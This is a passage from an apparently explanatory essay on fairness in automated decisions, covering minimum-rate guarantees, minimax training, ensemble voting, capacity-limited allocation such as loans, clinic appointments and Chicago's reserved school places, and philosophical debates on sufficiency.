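A designer who cannot put numbers on utility can set a minimum rate instead. The decision rule then weights each approval by how much it adds to the chosen rate. A loan to someone with repayment probability p adds p to the expected number of would-be repayers with loans and one to the number of people selected. For the lender in the example, this gives three different thresholds.

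| Minimum applies to | Approve when | Threshold | Value of λ at which the threshold reaches one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 3p − 2 + λ(1.5p − 0.5) ≥ 0 | (4 + λ)/(6 + 3λ) | None |
| Recall | 3p − 2 + λp ≥ 0 | 2/(3 + λ) | 3 |
| Selection rate | 3p − 2 + λ ≥ 0 | (2 − λ)/3 | 1 |

A minimum for recall or selection rate can push the threshold below the borrower's break-even point. For example, requiring 75 per cent recall in B brings λ to 3.67 and the threshold down to 0.3. A rate is a safe substitute for utility only while the threshold stays in the range where people benefit.

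Mittelstadt and colleagues impose minimum rates after training by adding a separate offset to each group's scores, which has the same effect as moving that group's threshold. They try many combinations of offsets, record the accuracy and the lowest group rate for each, and discard any combination that is worse than another on both measures. A designer then picks the most accurate remaining combination that reaches the required rate.

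Their test on the Adult data, in which women's selection rate rose to meet men's, also measured the true negative rate (one minus the false positive rate). Parity tended to lower this rate for the better-served group. With a minimum, the worse-served group's rate rose until the two were nearly equal, and the gap then stayed close to zero. The researchers found a similar pattern for recall, but had fewer than ten usable combinations.

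They also compared the accuracy of the two approaches. A suitable minimum rate can bring the gap down to any chosen size or below, but the resulting rule is typically less accurate than a parity rule because it cannot close the gap by lowering the better-off group's rate. However, of the three ways they tried to raise women's selection rate, only standard parity reduced accuracy for men.

The researchers measured all these results on the same data they used to tune the offsets, because noise in new data would have blurred the graphs. The results therefore show how the method works, but not whether its guarantees hold for new applicants. The researchers have since made the method easier to use. *OxonFair* (2024) presents a toolkit that lets a designer request the most accurate model with a recall of at least 70 per cent in every group, and demonstrates it on images of skin conditions. Another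 setting forces levelling up, and designers can combine it with ordinary parity measures.

### Minimax training

An older approach puts the price into the training of the model. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, aimed to make the highest error rate of any group as low as possible, which is maximin applied to errors. They treated training as a game between a learner and a regulator:

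1. The regulator gives each group a weight, which at first is its share of the data.
2. The learner fits the model with the lowest weighted error.
3. The regulator raises the weights of groups with high errors, relative to the rest.
4. After many rounds, the final system picks one of the learner's models at random for each decision.

If the learner can solve its part exactly, the highest error among K groups is within ε of its lowest possible value after ln K/(2ε²) rounds. For four groups and an ε of one percentage point, that is about 7,000 rounds.

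The 2021 work also contains a short proof that a model with equal error rates cannot give any group a lower error rate than the minimax model does. Suppose a model gives every group the same error rate, e. The minimax model makes the highest group error rate as low as possible, so none of its groups can have an error rate above e, and some may have a lower one. The proof compares the error rates of models of the same type, not their utility. A group could have fewer errors under minimax and still be worse off if the remaining errors were more harmful.

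A second version of the algorithm sets a limit, γ, on every group's error and then minimises overall error. After each round, the weight of group k changes to

λₖ = max(λₖ + η(errorₖ − γ), 0),

where η sets the size of the step. The weight rises while the group's error is above the limit and falls when the error is below it, but it stops at zero. In effect, the algorithm finds shadow prices by trial and error.

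Algorithms that equalize error rates generally need negative weights, which reward a model for making mistakes about some people. Negative weights can also undermine many training methods, which rely on the error they minimize having a single lowest point. Diana and colleagues could therefore run a meaningful comparison using linear regression on only one of their datasets, hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul grouped by season, where the weights happened to stay positive. Equalizing the errors made predictions worse for winter and autumn and no better for spring or summer.

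The difference was greater on the COMPAS data, where the protected groups were defined by race and by sex at the same time. Under minimax, the highest group error was about 32.5 per cent and the lowest 29.5 per cent. Equalizing the errors gave every group an error of 38 or 39 per cent, so even the worst-served group did worse than under minimax. Some of that increase may come from the type of model, because a designer with complete freedom to add deliberate mistakes for the better-served groups could have equalized every group's error at 32.5 per cent. Both sets of results are for the training data.

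Minimax is trivial for a single type of error, because a court can give every group a false positive rate of zero by labelling nobody as high risk. The version that minimises overall error while limiting each group's rate is more useful here. On the COMPAS data, minimising overall error without a limit gave one group a false positive rate of about 37 per cent and the others lower rates. Limiting the rate to 5 per cent in every group gave an overall error of 39 per cent, and a limit of zero raised it to 44 per cent.

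A group that is hard to predict can dominate minimax training even when nothing would help it much. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) instead maximises the smallest relative improvement of any group. This measure accounts for both a group's starting point and the best result it could have. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) focuses on the worst-off group while protecting the privacy of people in the training data. In the paper's experiments, its algorithm served that group better than other private methods did, without reducing overall accuracy.

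### Small groups and combined models

A model can meet a minimum on the training data and still fall below it in use, especially for a small group. To check a group's recall, a hospital needs data from patients in that group whom it did not use for training. But holding back patients' data makes the model worse, and a small group has few patients to divide between training and testing.

*OxEnsemble* (Rystrøm, Fu and Russell, 2026) avoids this conflict by training 21 related models on medical images. Each model learns from a different part of the data, and the part it was not trained on is used to enforce a minimum recall for every group. The models then decide each case by majority vote. Across the 21 models, every image is used for both training and checking. The models share most of their structure, so a decision takes about as long as with a single model.

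Voting preserves a minimum if the models meet a condition called competence. Within each group, sick patients whose disease is missed by 40 to 50 per cent of the models must be more common than those missed by 50 to 60 per cent, and the same must hold for every other pair of equally wide bands on either side of 50 per cent. The vote then finds at least as many of the group's sick patients as the average model does. So if every model finds at least 70 per cent of the group's sick patients, the vote does too.

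The same argument does not apply to parity. Suppose three models each have a recall of 70 per cent in two groups. In the first group, they make independent mistakes, so a majority vote has a recall of 78 per cent. In the second group, all three miss the same patients, so the vote's recall stays at 70 per cent. The vote creates a gap of 8 points, but both groups still have at least the 70 per cent that the hospital promised. Rystrøm and colleagues prove only a loose limit on the size of such a gap, and argue that it matters less when it arises because one group did better than expected.

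Voting can also lower recall. If three independent models each have a recall of 40 per cent, a majority vote finds only 35 per cent of the sick patients. For models with independent errors, competence requires a recall above 50 per cent. Real models often make the same mistakes, so the cut-off varies. In tests on two of the datasets, however, no group achieved competence when the required recall was below 50 per cent.

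A hospital also has to aim higher than the rate it wants to guarantee. To be confident of a recall of k on n new patients with the disease, it should require

k + z√(k(1 − k)(1/m + 1/n))

on the m patients it uses for checking, where z depends on the level of confidence. Suppose m and n are both 60. To be 95 per cent confident of a 70 per cent recall, the hospital must require about 84 per cent. With 600 patients in each set, about 74 per cent is enough. Small groups therefore need a larger safety margin, and a higher required recall usually means more false alarms.

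The researchers tested the method on images of skin cancer, other skin conditions and glaucoma, and grouped patients by age, skin type and race. For the skin datasets, they varied the minimum recall from 50 to 100 per cent and averaged the best accuracy each method achieved.

| Method | Skin conditions, by skin type | Skin cancer, by age |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 51.3% | 65.7% |
| Ordinary vote, no minimum during training | 57.0% | 69.8% |
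| OxEnsemble | 67.7% | 71.1% |

The improvement was largest for skin conditions, where the smallest group had only 60 positive cases. Some violations of the minimums remained on new data. Parity did better in practice than in theory. On the glaucoma images, OxEnsemble was the only method that kept the gap in recall below four percentage points.

### Minimums for training data

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they collect people's preferences between pairs of answers to use as training data. Asking people is expensive, so developers often use another AI model to predict most of the preferences, and the predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) study whom a developer should ask when it can afford to collect only a limited number of preferences directly from people. They define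 a person's utility as one minus the average squared error in the preferences recorded for that person, where a preference the person gave directly has no error.

They prove that a developer who maximises average utility can miss minimums that it could have met. In one version of their example, there are two groups with one person each, and the developer can ask one question. Without an answer, the first person's utility is 0.6 and the second's is 0.3. Whoever answers gets a utility of 1. The minimums are 1 for the first person and 0.3 for the second, so the developer can meet both by asking the first person, which gives an average of 0.65. Asking the second person gives a higher average, 0.80, but leaves the first person at 0.6, below the minimum.

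This example shows that an average does not reflect what people were promised. It does not show that averages neglect the worst off, because choosing by the average here favours the person with the lower utility. Whether the developer should have promised the first person a utility of 1 is a separate question.

The second result is that if the groups do not overlap and the developer can meet all the minimums together, some set of positive group weights makes a weighted average highest at a choice that satisfies every minimum. That choice also has the highest ordinary average of all the choices that satisfy the minimums. In the example, an answer raises the first person's utility by 0.4 and the second person's by 0.7, so the first person's weight must be at least 1.75 times the second's.

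To construct the weights, the researchers rank each group's questions by the expected error in the guess. They pick enough from the top of each list to meet that group's minimum, then use the rest of the budget on the remaining questions with the largest expected errors. Finally, they set the weights so that every chosen question ranks at least as high as every question not chosen. Ties can remain, as with the 300 applicants at 0.6, so the developer may still have to choose the right one of several equally good options.

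The weights have to be calculated from the data and the minimums. Doubling the weight of one favoured group will not meet every set of minimums. The proof uses the true expected errors, but a developer has to estimate these before asking anyone.

The experiments show how strongly weights can redirect human feedback, although they did not set minimums. The researchers used simulated users and a budget that covered 20 per cent of the questions. When they doubled the weight of a random tenth of the users, that group received more than a third of the budget. The quality of its data rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, while quality fell both on average and for the worst-served tenth of users. The effect was much weaker after training. In the two collections where the researchers compared four settings of the weights, the trained models' ability to predict preferences varied by at most 0.13 points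 on any measure. A group can therefore reach its minimum in the training data and see almost no benefit in the finished model.

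## What happens when there are too few places to go round?

So far, the lender in the loan example has had enough money to approve everyone, so it could raise group B's utility without refusing anyone in group A. But many decision makers have limited capacity, such as a hospital with a fixed number of specialist appointments or a selective school with a fixed number of places. Once these are filled, giving one group an extra place means taking one from another group, so a minimum guarantee leaves other applicants worse off as well as the decision maker.

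### The lender with 800 loans

Suppose the lender can make at most 800 loans. Its original rule already reaches that limit by lending to 600 people in A and 200 in B, all with a 0.9 chance of repaying. To raise B's utility from 0.17 to 0.20, it must still lend to another 75 people in B, who have a 0.6 chance, but now it must also refuse 75 of A's best applicants to stay within the limit. A's utility falls from 0.51 to 0.446, and the lender's earnings fall from 560 to 492.5. Without the limit, the same guarantee reduced the lender's earnings by only 15 and didn't change A's utility.

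Each loan moved from A to B adds 0.4 to B's total utility and takes 0.85 from A's. The lender loses 0.7 in profit on A and has an expected loss of 0.2 on B, a total of 0.9. The shadow price of B's utility is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, compared with 0.5 when there was money for everyone. As in the earlier example with two groups of refugees, B's gain depends on A's loss, so this is not levelling down. But applicants as a whole lose 0.45 with every move.

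Some minimums also become incompatible. If the regulator promised A its original 0.51, the lender would have no loans left to raise B above 0.17. The highest minimum that both groups can have at once is about 0.279. After k loans have moved, A's total utility is 510 − 0.85k and B's is 170 + 0.4k. B remains the worse-off group until the two totals meet at k = 272, and moving more loans would make A the worse-off group. At k = 272, the lender earns about 315.

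When the lender had enough money for every applicant, the highest minimum utility it could guarantee to every group was 0.29. Group A's utility stayed at 0.51, and the lender earned 500. Under the capacity limit, the same policy gives the groups equal utility.

### Why the highest minimum ends in equality

*Resource-constrained Fairness* proves that this happens much more generally. Suppose a hospital has a fixed number of follow-up appointments and measures each group's harm as the share of its cancer patients who don't get one. The hospital wants to minimize the greatest harm to any group.

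1. The hospital uses every appointment. If it had any left, it could give them to the worst-off groups and reduce the greatest harm.
2. Suppose one group still suffered less harm than the worst-off groups. The hospital could take a few appointments from that group and share them among the worst-off.
3. Harm to the worst-off groups would fall. Harm to the group that gave up appointments would rise, but if the transfer were small enough it would stay below the old maximum.
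4. The greatest harm would then be smaller than before, so the hospital could not have started from the best division. In the best division, every group suffers the same harm.

The proof assumes that each extra place reduces a group's harm. In the loan example, this stops being true once B has 500 loans, which is why B stopped at 0.29 when money was plentiful. The proof also assumes that the decision maker can divide places finely, for instance by lottery. With only a few places, the groups may come close to equality without reaching it.

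A less obvious assumption is that the better-off group has places to give up. This always holds for recall, because a group with no places has a recall of zero and cannot be the better-off one, but it can fail for utility. In the refugee example, maximin sent all of group B to the better location and left group A with no places to give up, yet A's employment rate was still 0.7, compared with 0.2 for B.

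When places are scarce, setting the minimum as high as possible makes the groups equal only in the measured harm. When both groups in the loan example have a utility of 0.279, the lender refuses 59 per cent of the people in A who would repay and 33 per cent of those in B. Setting the highest possible minimum for recall would instead produce equal opportunity. Scarcity therefore makes a minimum equivalent to an equality requirement only when the minimum is as high as possible. With a minimum of 0.20, A still has much higher utility than B. Levelling down also remains possible under a capacity limit, since a decision maker could make the groups equal by leaving places empty.

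### How the cost varies with the number of places

To isolate the effect of fairness, *Resource-constrained Fairness* compares two selections of the same size, one that finds as many people with the outcome as possible and one that equalises harm. The second can be reached from the first by swapping people one for one. Recall can fall by at most p/b, where p is the share of the population that loses a place and b is the base rate. It falls that far only if every swap replaces someone who has the outcome with someone who does not.

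In the 800-loan example, equal utility requires 272 swaps among 2,000 applicants, so p, the number of swaps as a share of applicants, is 13.6 per cent. Dividing p by the overall base rate of 61.5 per cent shows that recall can fall by at most 22 percentage points. It actually falls by less than 7 points, because each swap replaces an applicant who has a 0.9 chance of repaying with one who has a 0.6 chance.

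The number of swaps cannot exceed the number of places, the number of people without places or, with two groups, the size of the smaller group. A programme that accepts 95 per cent of applicants can therefore make at most 5 swaps per 100 applicants, so the loss from meeting the guarantee must be small. The bound is less reassuring when places are very scarce. If 2 per cent of people get a place and 20 per cent have the outcome, recall can fall by at most 10 points, but it could not have been above 10 per cent to begin with, so in principle it could fall to zero.

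The researchers then measured the loss of precision (another name for positive predictive value) on six datasets, for every selection rate from 1 to 100 per cent. The table gives the average loss in percentage points.

| Predicted outcome | Equal recall | Equal selection rates | Cost is highest when selecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, American census | 0.9 | 2.5 | Few people |
| Low risk of reoffending, COMPAS | 1.4 | 2.6 | Few people |
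| High-level job, Dutch census | 0.7 | 2.8 | A medium share |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.3 | 0.5 | Most people |
| Wearing earrings, celebrity photographs | 0.9 | 6.9 | Few people |
| Skin cancer, photographs | 0.0 | 0.1 | Few people |

These averages are small partly because they include many selection rates at which fairness causes almost no loss. For the celebrity photographs, the loss from equal selection rates peaked near the difference between the sexes' base rates, which was 30 points. A hospital or school should look at the loss for the number of places it has.

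The researchers also changed one property of the income data at a time. The loss from requiring equal recall or equal selection rates fell when they narrowed the difference in base rates or made the disadvantaged group smaller. Adding random noise to everyone's data also reduced the loss, but only because the model had become worse at picking people. Adding noise only to the disadvantaged group's data increased the loss, and did so faster for equal recall than for equal selection rates.

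A decision maker can sometimes add places instead of moving them. The lender could reach 0.20 for B without taking loans from A if it had 875 loans to make, and 0.29 if it had 1,100. There is a limit to how many extra places are needed to equalise selection rates. If a disadvantaged group is 20 per cent of the population and 10 per cent of the population is currently selected, extra places for at most 2.5 per cent of the population will bring the group level with everyone else. Recall has no such limit, because a bad enough model might select the group's sick patients only after all its healthy ones.

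### Most places for the group about which least is known

*Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (February 2026) directly analyses the problem that the noise experiment points to. The paper defines a group's utility as its number of successes per member. A success is a place that goes to someone who has the outcome, such as an appointment for a patient who is actually ill.

When places are limited, maximin equalises successes per member, provided that each group would gain successes from extra places and the decision maker can adjust the rule for each group separately. Equal opportunity equalises recall, which is successes per member divided by the base rate. The two requirements therefore pick the same rule when base rates are equal, but otherwise equal opportunity gives the group with the higher base rate more places than maximin does. In the 800-loan example, equal numbers of repaid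 loans would require moving 240 loans from A to B, while equal recall would require moving about 164.

Suppose a clinic has ten appointments and two groups of 1,000 people, each with ten people who have a rare disease. The clinic can tell from its records which ten people in the first group have the disease, but it has no useful records for the second group, so each person there has a 1 per cent chance of having it. The clinic would find ten cases by giving every appointment to the ten people it has identified. To give both groups the same expected number of cases found, it must give 99 per cent of its appointments to the second group, because an appointment there is only a hundredth as likely to find a case. It can then expect to find about 0.2 cases in total.

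The paper proves the general version for two groups. If the better-known group has a larger share of its members above every high level of estimated risk, maximin gives the other group at least as many places per member. Equal opportunity does the same when base rates are equal. Both are then stricter than demographic parity, which would give the two groups the same number of places per member.

The price of fairness here is the number of successes without the requirement divided by the number with it. In the clinic it is about 50. If each group had 10,000 members and still only ten cases, it would be about 500, and it would keep rising without limit for rarer diseases. Hardt and colleagues wanted decision makers to bear the consequences of poor information, but under a capacity limit patients bear them too. Until the clinic gathers better records on the second group, nearly ten people whose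 illness it could have found go without an appointment.

### Two rules that limit the loss

Proportional fairness is a compromise between maximin and maximising the total. For two groups of equal size, it maximises the product of their average utilities. For groups of different sizes, it maximises the sum of the logarithms of the averages, weighted by size. A place should move from one group to another whenever the percentage gain in the second exceeds the percentage loss in the first. In the clinic, each group gets five appointments and about 5.05 cases are found.

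*Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* proves that with two equal groups and accurate risk estimates, proportional fairness keeps at least half of the successes the decision maker could otherwise have had. Let H₁ and H₂ be the groups' expected successes under the rule, and let t₁ and t₂ be the last selected person's chance of success in each group. Suppose the decision maker could get more successes by giving group 1 some of group 2's n₂ places.

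- At the best division, moving one place changes both groups' successes by the same percentage, so t₁/H₁ = t₂/H₂.
- Everyone selected in group 2 has a chance of at least t₂, so H₂ ≥ n₂t₂. Combining this with the equation gives H₁ ≥ n₂t₁.
- Anyone in group 1 who gains a place has a chance of at most t₁, so even moving all n₂ places adds at most n₂t₁ successes, which is no more than H₁.

The largest possible total is therefore at most H₁ + H₂ + H₁, which cannot exceed 2(H₁ + H₂). With unequal groups, the guaranteed fraction is the population share of the group that would gain places under the largest-total rule, so it is only a fifth if that group makes up a fifth of the population.

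The paper's second proposal, achievable equal opportunity, changes what counts as a missed case. Ordinary equal opportunity compares each group's successes with the number of people in the group who have the outcome, while the new version compares them with the most successes the group could have had if it had every place. In the clinic, the first group could have had ten successes and the second only 0.1, so giving each group five appointments achieves half of what was possible for both.

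With m groups, achievable equal opportunity keeps at least 1/m of the possible successes, and one of the paper's examples shows that this bound cannot be improved. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 places and ten groups of 1,000 people. Everyone in one group has a 50 per cent chance of success, and everyone in the other nine has a 1 per cent chance. Giving all the places to the first group produces the best expected total, 50 successes. Achievable equal opportunity gives each group ten places, which produces 5 successes from the first group and 0.9 from the other nine combined. That total of 5.9 is slightly above the guaranteed minimum of 5. The bound weakens as the number of groups grows, so it is most useful when there are only two or three.

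The paper also simulates a less extreme case with two equal groups. Out of 10,000 people, about 23 have the outcome, and there are 100 places. (Its text gives these counts per 1,000 people, but the probabilities it reports correspond to 10,000.)

| Rule | Share of places for the better-known group | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 100% | 1.6 |
| Proportional fairness | About half | 1.3 |
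| Maximin or equal opportunity | Just over a quarter | 1.1 |

Maximin lost about 30 per cent of the successes in this simulation. In another simulation, with places for 15 per cent of the population, maximin lost about 8 per cent and proportional fairness about 4 per cent. The groups' risks also differed between the simulations, so only part of the difference in losses is due to the number of places.

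The next table applies these rules to the lender with 800 loans. The proportional and achievable rules use applicants' utility instead of the number of repaid loans.

| Requirement | Loans moved from A to B | Utility of A | Utility of B | Lender's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 560 |
| Minimum of 0.20 | 75 | 0.446 | 0.20 | 492.5 |
| Proportional fairness | 88 | 0.436 | 0.205 | 481 |
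| Equal share of achievable utility | 99 | 0.426 | 0.209 | 471 |
| Equal false negative rates | 164 | 0.371 | 0.235 | 413 |
| Highest common minimum | 272 | 0.279 | 0.279 | 315 |

Proportional fairness and the achievable rule limit the loss because they don't guarantee any group a particular level of utility. If B's applicants became riskier, both rules would allow B's utility to fall, while a fixed minimum would require the lender to move more loans to B. A regulator has to choose between limiting the loss and guaranteeing a minimum, because no rule can always do both when capacity is limited.

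### Reserved places

The simplest way to protect a group when places are scarce is to reserve some for it. This sets a minimum selection rate, so it guarantees access but not benefit. If a regulator reserved 275 of the 800 loans for B, the lender would give them to B's best applicants, and B's utility would be 0.20. If the regulator reserved 600, the lender would have to lend to 100 people with a 0.3 chance of repaying, who would be worse off on average from borrowing.

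Chicago's selective public high schools have reserved places by neighbourhood since 2010. *Selective enrollment high schools in Chicago* (Barrow, Sartain and de la Torre, 2018) reports that 13,400 students applied for 3,600 places in 2015–16. Each school gives 30 per cent of its places to the top scorers from anywhere in the city. It divides the rest equally among four tiers of census tracts, grouped by socioeconomic status, so each tier gets 17.5 per cent. *For Families Applying to High School* (Chicago Public Schools, 2025) describes the same division for entry in 2026. The legal future of schemes to widen access is uncertain. The US Supreme Court has taken up a challenge to one in Maryland, as Meltzer (2026) reports in *What a Supreme Court case about magnet school admissions could mean*.

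The reserved places widened access. At the most competitive schools, students from the poorest tier received 18 per cent of offers in 2012–13, compared with 8 per cent in a simulation that used scores alone. To find out whether admission helped, Barrow and colleagues compared students just above their tier's cut-off score with students just below it, two groups that should have been very similar. Among those from the poorest tier, admission lowered the average grade in the eleventh year of school from 2.78 to 2.49 on a four-point scale.

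The fuller study, *The Role of Selective High Schools in Equalizing Educational Outcomes* (Barrow, Sartain and de la Torre, 2017), found no effect on test scores. But admitted students from the poorest tier were 16 percentage points less likely to attend a selective college than those who narrowly missed admission. Admitted students generally felt safer and had better relationships with their classmates, which families may reasonably value more than grades. The comparison covers only students near the cut-off, so those who cleared it easily may have fared differently.

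Barrow and colleagues suspect that class rank explains why a place at a sought-after school can lower a student's chances. Low-income students from richer neighbourhoods, who had to clear a higher cut-off and so ranked higher among their classmates, did not suffer the same losses. Angrist, Pathak and Zárate (2019), in *Choice and Consequence*, found that attending a selective school lowered mathematics test scores. The effect was similar for applicants whom the reserved places were unlikely to help, which counts against the idea that the schools were too demanding for students admitted through those places. They traced the loss to students missing out on the Noble Network, a group of high-performing charter schools that many would otherwise have attended.

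Both explanations may be right, since one concerns grades and college places and the other mathematics scores. In either case, the value of a reserved place depends on what the student gives up to take it. Chicago can check its 17.5 per cent rule by counting offers, but to guarantee a benefit it would also have to estimate how each tier's students would have done elsewhere.

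## Which differences between groups does a minimum guarantee leave in place?

In the loan example, a lender with enough money for everyone can meet a minimum utility of 0.20 and still refuse 55.9 per cent of the people in B who would repay, compared with 25 per cent in A. A's utility is then about two and a half times B's. Anyone who thinks this leaves B with a grievance must appeal to something other than the minimum, because the lender has met it.

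### How far the gaps can grow

A utility minimum does restrict errors a little. Only 51 per cent of B's applicants would repay, so even a lender that made no bad loans in B would have to approve 39 per cent of the applicants who would repay to reach 0.20. B's false negative rate therefore cannot exceed about 61 per cent, but the guarantee does not tie it to A's rate.

Suppose the lender buys bank records that show exactly who in A will repay. It approves those 720 people and refuses the other 280. A's false negative rate drops to zero and its utility rises to 0.72, while B's results don't change. The gap in false negative rates grows from 31 to 56 percentage points, and the gap in utility grows from 0.31 to 0.52.

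Nobody in B is worse off, and cancelling A's improvement would be levelling down. B's applicants might still ask why the lender spent its money on A's records, since perfect records on B would have raised its profit by 385, compared with 300 for A. A lender that finds A's records easier to buy can still choose them, because it has already met B's minimum.

### When an average hides a wrongful detention

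The gap looks worse when the error is a wrongful detention. In an invented example, a court decides whether to detain or release 1,000 defendants from one group, 700 of whom would commit no offence if released. It detains 100 defendants, including 40 of those 700. If a defendant's utility is 1 when released and -4 when detained, the group's average utility is 0.50, which is also the required minimum.

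The court then replaces weekly office visits with a phone call, which is worth 0.1 to each person it releases. Average utility rises to 0.59, so the court can detain 17 more people and still meet the minimum. In the worst case, all 17 are harmless. Easier check-ins for 883 people then offset 17 wrongful detentions in the average, although the people in jail gain nothing from the phone calls.

Philosophers disagree about whether many small benefits can outweigh a large harm to one person. Knight (2021), in *Enough is too much*, discusses T. M. Scanlon's case of someone suffering electric shocks in a television transmitter room during the World Cup final. Rescuers can stop the shocks only by interrupting the broadcast. Knight agrees that they should, but offers another case where adding up small benefits seems acceptable. An airport replaces a shabby terminal, which gives ten million passengers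 a year shorter queues and nicer surroundings, although a handful of builders will probably suffer serious injuries. Knight suspects that the transmitter case persuades people partly because they can picture one victim but not the crowd of viewers.

Wrongful detention partly resembles both cases. The people a court will wrongly detain are as anonymous as the injured builders when the court sets its threshold, but the defendant is a particular person by the time a judge signs an order. The court also detains people deliberately, whereas the airport tries to prevent injuries.

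John Rawls's theory of justice gives another reason to count detention separately. Rawls ranks equal basic liberties above equal opportunity, and equal opportunity above the fair distribution of resources (Timmer 2021, *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*). A regulator who accepted that ranking would not let more convenient check-ins offset a loss of liberty.

These arguments support fewer wrongful detentions, but not necessarily equal rates of them. A harmless person in jail has the same complaint whatever the false positive rate is in another group, and detaining more harmless people from that group would not resolve it. People in the group with the higher rate can also have a second complaint if poor records or biased policing explain the gap, as in the COMPAS dispute. That complaint is much weaker if the gap comes from applying one well-founded threshold to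 groups with different risks.

### Capping errors as well

A regulator could keep the utility minimum and also cap each group's false positive rate. In the court example, this rate starts at 5.7 per cent and rises to 8.1 per cent with the 17 extra detentions. A cap of 6 per cent would stop the court after two of these detentions. The cap would also keep the difference between groups to at most six percentage points, without requiring the court to detain more harmless people from a better-treated group.

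The cap reduces public protection most where predictions are poor. At first, the court detained 60 people who would have reoffended and 40 who would not. If it had no useful information and detained people at random, seven in ten of those detained would be harmless. A 6 per cent cap would then allow about 60 detentions, of which only 18 would prevent an offence. This loss of protection would give the court a reason to improve its information, but some of the people harmed by the extra offences might belong to the group that the cap protects.

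In lending, a regulator would cap the false negative rate instead, which is the same as setting a minimum recall. To bring B's rate down to 40 per cent, the lender must make 210 extra loans in B, which raises B's utility to 0.254 and lowers the lender's earnings to 518. The minimum utility of 0.20 then has no further effect. A cap below 29.4 per cent, like the minimum recall of 75 per cent, would force the lender to make loans that harm borrowers on average.

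A cap is also a group statistic. The 6 per cent limit still allows 42 people to be wrongfully detained, and each of them would need some other protection, such as a hearing to challenge the prediction.

### Frankfurt's case for enough

The argument for disregarding inequality above a minimum comes mostly from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. He wrote in 1987, in a sentence Knight quotes, that what matters morally is "not that everyone should have the same but that each should have enough". His later book *On Inequality* argues that economic inequality is not objectionable in itself, as Rondel (2016) explains in *Egalitarians, sufficientarians, and mathematicians*.

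*How Thresholds Matter* (Axelsen and Shields, 2025) reproduces one of Frankfurt's examples. Ten people each need five units of medicine to live, but there are only forty units. If everyone got four units, all ten would die, whereas giving five units each to eight people could save those eight. Frankfurt thinks it would be grotesque to insist on equality here.

This defence of "enough" applies only if the minimum is enough. For Frankfurt, people have enough money when they are content with what they have, or when it would be reasonable for them to be. A regulator who chose 0.20 because the lender could easily afford it has not shown that it meets this standard. At that level, 225 people in B still go without loans they could expect to gain from.

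Frankfurt also suggested that, when there is too little for everyone, as many people as possible should have enough. Critics reply that this can favour people just below the line over those far below it. For example, two groups might have utilities of 0.19 and 0.05 when the minimum is 0.20. A lender that wanted as many groups as possible to reach the minimum would give the first group another 0.01, even if it could instead give the second group another 0.10.

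### Casal's objection and Shields's answer

In 2007, the philosopher Paula Casal separated two claims that defenders of sufficiency often make together. The positive thesis is that it is important for people to have enough. The negative thesis is that once they do, certain further concerns about distribution, such as equality, no longer apply. Casal objects mainly to the negative thesis.

Axelsen and Shields quote a case in which a hospital has given every patient enough medicine, food and comfort. It then receives a huge donation and arbitrarily spends it on luxuries for a few. Casal calls this unfair, although everybody still has enough. Similarly, a cancer clinic that guaranteed every group a minimum recall of 70 per cent could reserve a better scanner for one group once all had reached that level, and the other groups could not object under the guarantee.

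Larry Temkin's example, which Knight also discusses, is closer to ordinary discrimination. Two people who both have plenty apply for a job, and the employer rejects one because of race or religion. Temkin thinks the rejection plainly matters. If the minimum in the loan example were 0.15, a prejudiced lender could refuse 23 of B's 200 best applicants just because they belong to B, and B's utility would still be slightly above the minimum. The lender would lose about 16 in profit.

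Casal concluded that principles of sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority but not replace them, as Farrelly (2007), in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, reports. (Priority means giving more weight to a benefit the worse off its recipient is.)

Shields (2012), in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, replaces the negative thesis with a "shift thesis", which holds that reasons to benefit people change once they have enough, but need not disappear. Shields (2017), in *Reply to Critics*, describes one way this could happen. Suppose one reason for helping someone weakens as that person gets more, with weights of 8, 6, 4 and 2 for successive units, while another always has a weight of 5. The first reason is stronger for the first two units, and the second is stronger after that. The point where they cross is a threshold that comes from the reasons themselves.

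A regulator could apply the shift thesis by requiring a utility of at least 0.20 for B and giving each further unit a limited weight against profit. Since the shadow price of B's utility is 0.5, a weight of 0.6 would lead the lender to raise B's utility to 0.29, while a weight of 0.4 would lead it to stop at 0.20. The shift thesis does not determine that weight. Shields accepts that the thesis is only part of a theory of justice and does not settle which principles should apply above the threshold.

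### Knight's charge of excess

Knight thinks that many defenders of sufficiency ask for too much by giving it lexical priority. This means that bringing people up to the threshold, or closer to it, comes before any other distributive goal, no matter how much is lost elsewhere. Each row of the table shows two possible distributions when 100 units count as enough. In every row, lexical priority favours the distribution on the right, and Knight objects to that choice.

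| What the priority ignores | Rejected distribution | Chosen distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the benefit | One person at 200, one at 99 | Both at 100 |
| Number of people who benefit | Ten people at 200, one at 99 | All eleven at 100 |
| Responsibility and desert | Hard workers at 200, deliberate idlers at 99 | Hard workers at 100, deliberate idlers at 200 |
| Distribution above the threshold | Two people at 200, one at 99 | One person at 300, two at 100 |

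A minimum guarantee has the same structure if the decision maker must meet it no matter what is lost elsewhere. The last row is a particular problem for group guarantees. With a minimum of 0.20, a regulator would have to reject a rule that gave three groups 0.40, 0.40 and 0.199, but could accept one that gave them 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. If these were the only two options, the minimum would force the regulator to choose the more unequal one.

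The excess is more serious in some settings than in others. Minimums reduced employment only slightly in the refugee simulations, but the clinic with ten appointments came much closer to what Knight fears, since it gave up nearly all its diagnoses to make two groups equal.

Knight suggests weighing sufficiency against other goals. When the lender could make only 800 loans, A lost 0.85 units for every 0.40 that B gained. A regulator would therefore require the transfer only if it counted each unit B gained below the minimum as worth more than about 2.1 units lost by A.

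Choosing the weights is difficult, as Knight acknowledges. Suppose the threshold is 100, and each unit below it counts for 101 and each unit above it for 1. Two people at 200 and 99 then have a combined score of 20,199, and two people at 100 have 20,200. Even this weighted rule would therefore take 100 units from one person to give the other a single unit.

### Does justice stop at the minimum?

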